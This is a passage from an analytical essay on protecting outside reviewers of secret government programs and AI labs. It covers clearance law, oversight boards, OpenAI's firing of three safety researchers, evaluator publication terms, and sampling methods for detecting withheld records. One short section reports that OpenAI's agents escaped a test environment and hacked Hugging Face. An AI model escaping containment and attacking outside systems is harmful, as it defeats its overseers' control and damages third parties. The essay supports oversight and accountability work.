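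Going to court rarely helps, because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy denied Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base, a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, then dismissed him because his job required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissals. The Supreme Court ruled that the board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance. The board could check only whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied it, and whether the Navy had followed the proper steps. Justice Blackmun wrote that nobody has a right to a clearance and that predicting whether someone will keep secrets is a judgment for the agency.

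Lower courts have applied *Egan* to people who say an agency revoked their clearance out of prejudice or revenge, although Egan himself was not a reviewer and nothing suggests that the Navy was punishing him for his opinions. To decide whether a security reason is a pretext, a judge has to consider how good the reason is, which *Egan* mostly prevents. An agency that wants to get rid of a critic therefore needs only a plausible security concern.

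The Court left room for Congress to provide otherwise, and in 2014 Congress barred agencies from revoking clearances in retaliation for whistleblowing. Inspectors general hear complaints of such retaliation. The law covers reports of wrongdoing such as lawbreaking, gross mismanagement and dangers to public safety, made through approved channels. It is unlikely to protect a scientist who tells an agency that its new missile probably won't work, because that is a technical opinion rather than a report of wrongdoing.

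Reviewers are better protected if an agency other than the sponsor grants their clearance, because the sponsor then can't revoke it alone. The sponsor could still keep a reviewer out of its own programs by deciding that the reviewer has no need to know.

### JASON's broken contracts

A panel is harder to punish than one person, particularly if it has several customers. JASON has tested this twice. For about four decades, its main sponsor was DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Around the start of 2002, DARPA asked the panel to accept new members chosen by DARPA. JASON refused, and DARPA ended the contract.

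JASON had other customers, but they paid for their studies through DARPA, so DARPA's decision threatened the work for all of them. A more senior Pentagon office that oversaw defense research took over the panel after months of negotiation and a letter from Rush Holt, a physicist in Congress.

In 2019 the successor to that office, by then under Mike Griffin, dropped JASON. The Pentagon said only that its needs had changed and it now wanted one study instead of several. That hardly explained why it would close a contract that other agencies were also using, including the National Nuclear Security Administration, which had its own studies under way and rescued the panel.

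Having several sponsors let JASON survive both times, but it did not restore the requests and access the panel had lost. The nuclear agency could pay for a study of warheads, but it could not make Griffin's office ask JASON about hypersonic missiles or show the panel the test data. Having several sponsors is also less useful if they all pay through one of them. Separate contracts would be safer, each with a year's notice before it ends so that the panel could at least finish the studies it had begun.

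Choosing its own members also protects JASON, because a sponsor can't quietly replace two or three critics. The sponsor has to put up with them or drop the whole panel, which is more conspicuous and in both disputes brought in members of Congress. But this protection makes a complete break more likely, since DARPA might have kept paying a panel whose members it could change.

### Boards without members

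Congress can protect a reviewing body more firmly than a contract can, but only if the statute is explicit. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose majority had urged the government to end the NSA's telephone program, has five seats with six-year terms, and no more than three members may belong to one party. An earlier version of the board was part of the White House, and by law its members served at the president's pleasure. In 2007 Congress made the board an independent agency and deleted that provision, but it did not add any limit on the president's power to remove members.

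In January 2025 the Trump administration asked the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to resign, and removed them when they refused. One seat was already vacant, so Beth Williams, a Republican, was the only member left. The board needs three members to open a new investigation or issue a report.

Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The case went to Judge Reggie Walton, who had restricted the telephone program in 2009 while serving on the surveillance court. In May 2025 he ruled the removals unlawful, reasoning that Congress could not have meant to let the president dismiss at will the people who oversee his administration's use of surveillance powers. An appeals court put his ruling on hold that summer and later overturned it because the statute contains no limit on removal.

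An explicit limit on removal might have saved the members' jobs, if the courts had upheld it, but it would mostly have delayed the change in membership. With evenly staggered six-year terms, about three of the five seats (5 × 4/6 ≈ 3.3) come open during one presidential term anyway. The members who stayed could still have written dissents, which may be the most valuable thing a fixed term protects.

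The quorum rule did more damage. It lets an administration that dislikes oversight block investigations by leaving seats empty, without having to trust that its appointees will be friendly. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the remaining members finish any investigation that the full board had opened.

The Cyber Safety Review Board had even less protection. President Biden created it by executive order in 2021 to study major cyberattacks, with members from government and private companies. In 2024 it published a report that severely criticized Microsoft for security failures that had let Chinese hackers read US officials' email. In January 2025, on the new administration's first day, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, saying it wanted to stop the misuse of resources. The dismissals stopped the board's investigation of Salt Typhoon,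 a Chinese operation that had penetrated US telephone companies.

The department dismissed its other committees too, so there is little reason to think it was retaliating for a particular report. But the dismissals still removed an investigator that the telephone companies did not want. The board was already weak before its members left, because it had no power to demand evidence and so relied on companies to cooperate.

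### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside reviewers also depend on insiders who find documents for them and argue for giving them more. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that work on their own for long periods, escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examine internal records of the attack. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was OpenAI's technical contact for METR.

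OpenAI fired Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on October 1, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. A month earlier, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI treated the article as a leak. It also had reason to worry about secrecy because the authorities had recently arrested a Saudi national for allegedly bugging its meetings.

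Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's reporting, describes how OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff suspected them of telling Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, about the design of OpenAI's models. On some of the phones, the staff found that the Signal chats with Greenblatt were set to disappear. A week later, OpenAI fired all three researchers in simultaneous meetings.

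OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company told NPR that they had broken the policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It also said that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. In a statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), OpenAI's research leaders cited a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but gave no details and said the company generally keeps employment matters private.

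The researchers say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak says the company told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He had been working on an agreement among AI companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He says OpenAI authorized him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the draft he shared.

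Wang says the stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Wang had been given the access for recruiting and had asked IT staff to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

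These accounts conflict less than they seem. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyze the records of the attack, so a message to him from Korbak could have been normal help for a reviewer, a leak of model designs, or some of both. A leak investigation came first, which fits OpenAI's version. The lack of written reasons fits the researchers' version, as does the fact that all three had been pressing the company on safety. Mowshowitz, who sided with the researchers largely because of OpenAI's past conduct, accepted that a company with good reasons for a dismissal might still be unable to publish them. No outsider can settle the matter without seeing the messages and the policies that applied to them, and some of the messages no longer exist. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, but they also left the researchers without records that might have cleared them.

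### What happened to the reviews

The dismissals came two days after OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two other supporters of AI whistleblowers took this as evidence that companies under voluntary rules share only what they want to. The three fired researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR.

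METR was among the four assessors whose agreements OpenAI announced on November 16. Its first assignment is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The agreement counts against the researchers' prediction, but it isn't evidence of why they lost their jobs.

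On October 29, twenty House Democrats also took up the case, asking OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they also asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for talking to safety groups. They gave the company until November 13 to answer 11 sets of questions.

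Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organizations. His account is secondhand, but their fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had good cause to fire him. Employees who don't know which message got Korbak fired can only protect themselves by sending fewer messages. The new assessors are supposed to get part of their evidence from conversations with OpenAI's researchers, so they would learn less even if OpenAI never refused them anything.

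Whistleblower laws offer contacts like Korbak limited help. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that ordinary laws protect people who report violations, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers aren't illegal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further. It protects frontier lab employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to address it. It doesn't protect reports to a private evaluator. And most of what a contact does, such as explaining a file or suggesting which records to request, isn't reporting a danger.

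Companies could fix much of this themselves through their agreements with reviewers. An agreement could name the reviewers' contacts, state what those contacts may share, and require them to use a channel that keeps records for both sides. If the company removes a contact, it should have to tell the reviewers promptly and let them speak to that person once more. The fired researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules of this kind. Such rules would also help the company, because an employee who leaked a secret could not claim that the limits were unclear.

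### Access by permission

The new assessors at OpenAI have access for a fixed time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside the company for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives a term of six weeks. A fixed term can protect reviewers while it lasts, if the company can't end it early. But reviewers who would like a second term have the most to lose while writing up the first. A company could ease that pressure by deciding on renewal before it sees the draft.

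The White House accord, signed on September 29, 2026, added a public promise to this arrangement. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It may still have had some effect. OpenAI's November agreements came about seven weeks later, and the company described them as supporting its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But a company can keep the promise by using any outside auditor it likes, so a reviewer it drops has no claim under the accord as long as another takes over.

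### Access by law

The European Union's AI Act gives the strongest right of access now in force. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the act against companies that provide general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model if those documents aren't enough to judge whether the company is complying, or to investigate risks that might affect the whole EU. The Commission may ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

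This makes an outside expert depend on the Commission's goodwill rather than the company's. The company can't choose or dismiss the expert, but the Commission can decline to appoint them again. That is probably an improvement, because the Commission isn't selling the model. However, the Commission's powers are narrower than an embedded evaluator's access in one important way, because the act mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market. It is uncertain how far the Commission could examine a model that a lab in San Francisco uses only internally.

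US states have taken a similar approach, mostly through audits. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of frontier developers. A duty to be audited helps the public more than it helps any particular auditor, because the company can usually satisfy it by hiring a different one. Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed who the auditors should be. SB 813 originally proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that developers who volunteered get some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enroll with the state from 2027. Neither proposal gave auditors the right to enter a company without its consent.

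The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would go further. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bipartisan bill on July 23, 2026, with backing from colleagues including Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* summarizes the bill as requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit of whether they follow it. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to retain an organization licensed by the Commerce Department to judge continually whether the framework is good enough, including for models used inside the company.

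That second question is much more useful, since a company can follow a weak framework perfectly. Licensing assessors would also give the Commerce Department leverage over them. An assessor that offended a company could find other clients, but one that lost its license could not work for any of the largest developers. The bill includes conflict-of-interest rules for assessors and an annual study of their independence by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which should make abuse easier to notice.

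*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the bill in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December. The bill gives reviewers no protection until Congress passes it. If it passes, it would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Trahan's office, so reviewers working under state law would depend on how well the federal law worked. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

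### When a company resists

A legal right to information doesn't guarantee access to it. On November 16, the day OpenAI announced its four assessors, California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with a little public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to do so (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

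If the allegation is right, METR, which had no legal powers, saw more of the evidence about the attack than California did with subpoenas. That would not be very surprising, since a company has good reason to be careful with an office that can seek penalties and may gain some credit from cooperating with a nonprofit. But California can ask a court to order the company to hand over more, while METR could only have complained. The two kinds of access therefore work best together, with a voluntary review providing depth and a legal power available if the company stops cooperating.

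A company that is legally required to have an auditor can still replace one it finds too critical. US securities law addresses this through disclosure. A listed company that changes its financial auditor must announce the change within four business days and say whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed. It must also disclose any important disagreements between them during the last two financial years. The former auditor then writes a letter saying whether it agrees with this account, and the company must file the letter publicly. The company can still dismiss its auditor, but investors hear from both sides. A lab could accept the same rule in its contracts with evaluators. For a classified program, the two statements could go to the intelligence or armed services committees in Congress, whose members can read them without making secrets public.

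## Agreeing what reviewers may publish

Reviewers who keep their access may still be unable to tell the public what they learned. Agreements about secret material usually let the sponsor see a draft first. That can give the sponsor four powers, which an agreement should treat separately.

| Power | Legitimate use | Possible abuse | Limit to write into the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts | Correcting errors that only insiders would notice | Disputing tone and emphasis until the reviewers soften them | Comments in writing; the reviewers decide |
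| Redacting secrets | Keeping out designs, names or methods | Removing evidence that is merely embarrassing | A fixed list of categories, with a reason for each deletion |
| Approving the text | Trying out a reviewer the sponsor doesn't yet trust | Blocking an unfavorable report | No such power, or refusal only on listed grounds |
| Delaying release | Fixing a dangerous flaw before others can exploit it | Waiting until the report no longer matters | A date after which the reviewers may publish |

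Approval is the strongest of these, because a sponsor that can refuse the whole text can demand any change in exchange for releasing it. Redaction gives the sponsor less power, but it can still reverse the impression a report gives. Suppose reviewers find ten pieces of evidence, six suggesting that a program is safe and four suggesting that it isn't. If the sponsor removes three of the four as confidential, readers see six pieces of evidence for safety and one against, even though every remaining sentence is true. Reviewers who may write "the sponsor removed three items, all of them worrying" can correct most of that false impression without revealing what the items were.

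### Prepublication review

The US government's version of this control is called prepublication review. Frank Snepp, a CIA officer in Saigon until the city fell in 1975, published a book about the evacuation two years later without showing it to the agency. He had signed an agreement to publish nothing about the CIA without its approval. For the purposes of the case, the government accepted that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still ruled, without hearing oral argument, that he had breached his duty by skipping the review and had to hand over his earnings from the book. Three justices dissented.

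Outside reviewers can be bound in the same way. Anyone who gets access to sensitive compartmented information, which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods, signs a lifelong agreement to submit related writing for review. The agency agrees to respond within 30 working days.

The government's power to delete material is limited. In 1972 a federal appeals court ruled that the CIA could stop Victor Marchetti, another former officer, from publishing classified information but not information that was unclassified or already public. When he and a co-author submitted their manuscript, the CIA asked for more than 300 deletions. After negotiation, 168 remained. The publisher left blank spaces for those and printed in bold the passages the CIA had first objected to and then allowed. Readers could see how much was missing and where, and that the CIA had dropped about half of its objections.

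Five former employees of national security agencies later challenged the system in *Edgar v. Haines*. They argued that the rules were too vague, gave officials too much discretion and let reviews take too long. In 2021 the same appeals court found the rules reasonable in light of *Snepp*, and the Supreme Court later declined to take the case. Authors can still sue over particular deletions, but judges give great weight to an agency's view of what would harm national security, and a lawsuit can easily outlast public interest in the book. An author who hears nothing within the promised 30 days still can't safely publish.

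### Public versions of secret studies

The National Academies, which advise the government on science, have a better arrangement for their committees. Under a 1997 amendment to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, they must publish a committee's final report unless it would disclose material that the Freedom of Information Act exempts, such as classified information or trade secrets, in which case they must publish a shortened version without that material. The law lets the Academies decide what is exempt, and it forbids agencies to use advice from a committee that an agency managed or controlled. A sponsor therefore can't keep a whole study from the public just because part of it is secret.

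But the Academies can't declassify anything, so an agency can stop a report's release by classifying all of it. In 2007, a committee working for the Department of Homeland Security finished a study of terrorist threats to the electric grid. Its members believed that it contained nothing secret, but the department classified the whole report. After the Academies asked for the decision to be reconsidered, the department agreed to release all but several pages, which remained restricted to readers with clearances. The public got the report in November 2012. The original decision may have been sincere, since a list of a grid's weak points could help an attacker, but for five years it kept utilities and state regulators without clearances from using the work.

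### How AI labs' terms developed

OpenAI let a team from the Alignment Research Center, which later became METR, test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and the team ran a similar pilot with Anthropic's Claude. METR has since said that nobody should regard these exercises as audits. The testers worked under nondisclosure agreements and had neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what they found. They could not retrain GPT-4 or test the final version. Outsiders know about those limits partly because OpenAI chose to mention them in its own report on GPT-4.

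By late 2025 testers could often publish, but only with permission. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes contract terms that let testers use their work for noncommercial research if they reveal no confidential information and get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, and that METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have published reports after such checks. However, the quoted terms don't limit OpenAI to those two grounds for refusal, and they set no deadline for its answer.

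These contracts define confidential information very broadly. The definition covers the tester's own work product, the outputs of any model that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date, and the terms of the contract itself. A tester who discovered a dangerous ability before a model's release therefore couldn't warn the public without OpenAI's consent, and couldn't quote the clause that prevented it. Under another excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain secret. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these terms. According to Brundage and colleagues, labs usually grant deep access through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees.

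Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks, in February 2026. Under the new version, the company publishes periodic risk reports. In some circumstances, it will have outside experts of its choosing read the reports with few or no redactions and comment publicly.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) illustrates how this can work. METR read a private version of the August report. Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information from METR's review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. If Anthropic had had the right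 to approve the text, it could have blocked that second conclusion.

A companion report shows how much a sponsor can remove when reviewers lack such a right. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

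That ambiguity makes the redactions more serious, because a reader has to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and Cotra (2026) had warned in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that they can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. An accountant can sign a one-page opinion on a company's books because accountants broadly agree on how to reach it. Reviewers of AI models don't yet have that kind of agreement, so their reasoning needs to be public for others to correct it.

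### The September pledges and the October talks

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators who could publish their key findings "without editorial control." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. Within days OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence" and control their findings, and that they should disclose their methods and conflicts. Labs should protect sensitive information, it said, and agree with assessors on scope and access before testing. Both companies signed the one-page White House accord that month, but it did not cover how the reviews should work.

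The contracts were harder to agree on than the principle. Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as recently as October 5 both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by October 8. The labs already had contracts, one of which Reuters had seen, that could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent.

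Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

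The sources were anonymous and may have favored one side in the negotiations, but the companies' answers support part of their story. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI described a looser practice than its published terms from a year earlier, which required written approval for any publication. The timing suggests that the evaluators won better terms, though it doesn't show whether public attention helped them.

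On October 15, Anthropic described three levels of access, which Reuters summarized. Evaluators at the first level conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. Those at the third also get access like an employee's and have publication rights similar to the second level's. METR's embedded team is at the third level, and SecureBio is at the first.

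Anthropic has a reasonable case for starting newcomers at the first level, since it can't yet know how they handle secrets. But this puts the most control over the evaluators with the least reputation. A small organization hoping for promotion has a reason to write a first report that Anthropic will like. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. It could reduce the pressure by stating in advance that promotion depends on whether an evaluator kept Anthropic's secrets, and by letting someone who hasn't read the report decide.

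### The evaluators' conditions and the labs' secrets

Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter in September. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped found modern AI. They ask for four main things:

- **Independent control of findings.** This rules out approval of the text, but still leaves room for narrow redactions.
- **Broad access to the labs.** Without it, reviewers could control a report that contains very little.
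- **Protection from retaliation.** Control of the wording is worth little to an evaluator who is afraid to use it.
- **No other significant business with the lab.** Accenture's joint business with Anthropic appears to break this condition.

In October, METR also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they let evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access.

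The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has turned similar demands into a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum operating conditions for access, independence and transparency that a lab and an evaluator can agree on before a review starts. Transluce says its report on OpenAI will use AEF-1 to document the conditions under which its staff worked. Those conditions may not meet the standard, but if other evaluators document theirs the same way, readers can see which of two reviews gave its reviewers more freedom.

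Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would protect the labs' trade secrets by stopping an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The evaluators' computers are also a risk. METR (2026), an update on METR's own security, describes two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's public-facing systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes it lost no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

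Controlling what reviewers publish does little to prevent leaks to rivals or theft. An evaluator can memorize a training method and tell a rival about it without publishing it, and a thief can steal material before the report is finished. Confidentiality duties, security standards and waiting periods between labs address those risks better. Barring evaluators from working at two labs at once has a drawback, however, because a team that has seen only one lab can't easily tell whether that lab's practices are unusual.

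### The agreements signed in November

The four agreements that OpenAI announced on November 16 are the best evidence of what the bargaining has produced. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on settling disputes, cooling-off periods and publication. The assessors' announcements give more detail.

Transluce keeps editorial control of its report. OpenAI can read the report before release and ask for redactions of intellectual property and other nonpublic information. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go to the committee directly. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

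Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will study at least one. That is a large exception, given the risks of internal use. The committee can read those results and press the company to act on them, but nobody outside the organization will be able to judge whether the company did.

Apollo Research will publish two reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable." This rule is useful but may be hard to enforce. A finding about an unreleased model will nearly always involve something confidential, so OpenAI could usually cite confidentiality even if it had another motive. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It calls such rights "meta-transparency," the freedom to be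 open about what it couldn't be open about, and considers them essential.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has an unusual rule that Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI against rumor and keeps one employee's misunderstanding from misleading readers. But if an engineer said that a monitoring system was often switched off, and Apollo had no records to prove it, OpenAI could decline to confirm the statement. Apollo could then report that OpenAI had declined, but not what the engineer said. A better rule would let reviewers report an employee's statement anonymously, label it as unconfirmed and print the company's response beside it.

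The other two agreements are less clear. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some of what it learns. The magazine also objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor. Some variation is sensible when the tasks differ, but it makes the reports harder to compare. OpenAI says that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

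### Model terms and what they cost

Transluce's agreement and METR's November reviews of Anthropic both include "nonpublic information" as a ground for redaction. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is nonpublic, so this category barely limits what the sponsor can redact. A fairer agreement could contain six terms.

1. **Fix the scope in advance.** Both sides write down the questions, the systems covered and the reports that will follow. The reviewers may ask to widen the scope if they find something unexpected, but the sponsor can't narrow it without their consent. The sponsor loses the chance to steer them away from an uncomfortable discovery, and may have to spend more staff time than it planned.
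2. **Redact only by listed category.** A lab might list model weights, training methods, customer data and instructions that would help an attacker. Each deletion carries the name of its category. The sponsor risks leaving out a secret that it failed to foresee, so it should be able to add a category if an outside referee agrees.
3. **Set a deadline.** The sponsor has, say, 20 working days to correct facts and request redactions, after which the reviewers may publish. If they have found a flaw that others could exploit, the sponsor can have up to 90 days to fix it, a common limit in computer security. The sponsor has to assign knowledgeable staff to the draft, perhaps during a product launch, and a slow response could let a secret out.
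4. **Let reviewers say what was withheld.** They may state the category and rough amount of the missing material, whether it made the program look safer or more dangerous, and which conclusions depend on it. The sponsor will have to face questions about the gaps. It may also give something away, since a rival could learn from a hint that the missing evidence showed unusually fast progress.
5. **Send disputes to an outside referee.** The two sides choose the person together before work begins, and the referee sees the disputed passages under the same confidentiality rules. The sponsor gives up the last word and has to trust one more person with its secrets.
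6. **Keep a route to a regulator open.** Nothing in the agreement stops reviewers from telling a named public authority about a serious danger, with the full evidence. The sponsor may face an investigation or a penalty as a result, and might therefore show voluntary reviewers less.

The deadline matters more in AI than in most fields because the subject changes quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. If a lab spent six months on a draft, the report it released could be fairly accurate but describe a model the lab no longer used.

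The terms need some changes for classified work. Silence can't count as permission to publish a classified document, so an unanswered draft should go automatically to the referee and to the congressional committee that oversees the program. The list of categories could come from the program's classification guide, which already states what is secret and at what level.

The government has long used something like a referee, the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its members come from several departments, and it hears appeals from people who have asked an agency to declassify a document. In most of the documents it has decided, it has released at least some information that the agency wanted to withhold. This shows that an agency's first answer is often more restrictive than security requires, though not that most classification decisions are wrong, since people probably appeal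 their strongest cases. In AI, Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body to supervise auditors, with standards that the government would approve. That body could also settle disputes over redactions, as long as labs didn't appoint its members.

Letting testers report dangers to a regulator would change current practice the most. The excerpts that OpenAI published allow testers to disclose what a law or court order requires, if they try to limit the disclosure and let the company take part in the proceedings. A tester could therefore answer a subpoena but not volunteer a warning, and a regulator who hasn't heard of a danger won't know to send a subpoena. Labs have reason to fear this term, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows. They might accept a narrower version that covers only a specific, serious danger that the company has heard about and failed to address within a few days.

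A sponsor is unlikely to accept all six terms. Reviewers with little bargaining power should first insist on permission to say what was withheld. Transluce, Apollo and METR have each obtained some form of this permission, so another sponsor would find it hard to call the request unreasonable. It also helps enforce the other terms, because reviewers who are allowed to describe the terms they worked under can tell readers that they had no deadline, no referee and no way to warn a regulator.

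## Checking whether the sponsor has shown everything

Reviewers who are free to publish can still publish a false conclusion, because the sponsor usually chooses the records they read, the people who brief them and the period they study. The sponsor can use these choices to mislead them without lying. For example, a missile office that switched to an easier target in February could hand over complete and accurate results for every test since March without mentioning the switch, and reviewers who checked each result would find nothing wrong.

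### Comparing one record with another

Reviewers can start by asking how the sponsor selected each set of records. They need to know who searched for the records, which systems and dates the search covered, and what the searchers left out. For example, if a lab supplies "all safety test results" but the person who gathered them searched only one team's folder, the reviewers know to ask about the other teams.

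The next check is to pick items from one source and look for them in another that the sponsor keeps for a different purpose. Financial auditors do this routinely. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, warns in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, that auditors can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. An auditor who suspects that a company has left sales out of its books should instead pick shipping documents and look for the matching sales records.

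An AI lab's equivalent of a shipping document might be its log of computing jobs. Every test of a model uses computing time, so reviewers can pick jobs from the log and ask for the results of each. A lab that wanted to hide a test would have to alter the log as well as the results. Gaps within a single record can also be a warning, as with the transcripts OpenAI supplied after the Hugging Face attack.

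### What a clean sample proves

There are often too many records to trace them all, so reviewers have to draw a random sample. Suppose that a share *p* of the items is missing. The chance that *n* items drawn at random all turn up is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound on the missing share:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If reviewers look for 100 items and find them all, up to about 3 percent of the whole could still be missing. With 300 items, the bound falls to 1 percent. If one of the 100 items is missing, the bound rises to about 4.7 percent.

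Missing even three percent of the results may be too much. In a file of 10,000 test results, that would be 300, which could include every serious failure. People who hide evidence don't choose it at random, so reviewers should also take extra samples from places where bad news is likely, such as tests that ended early.

The calculation fails if the sponsor also supplied the list from which the reviewers drew their sample. Suppose a sponsor ran 1,000 tests, dropped 200 embarrassing ones, and gave the reviewers a list of the other 800. Reviewers who picked 100 tests from that list would find results for all of them and conclude that at most 3 percent were missing, when the true figure was 20 percent. Checking all 800 wouldn't reveal the omission. But if they picked 100 tests from a computing log that covered all 1,000, the chance of picking none of the dropped tests would be less than one in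 a billion.

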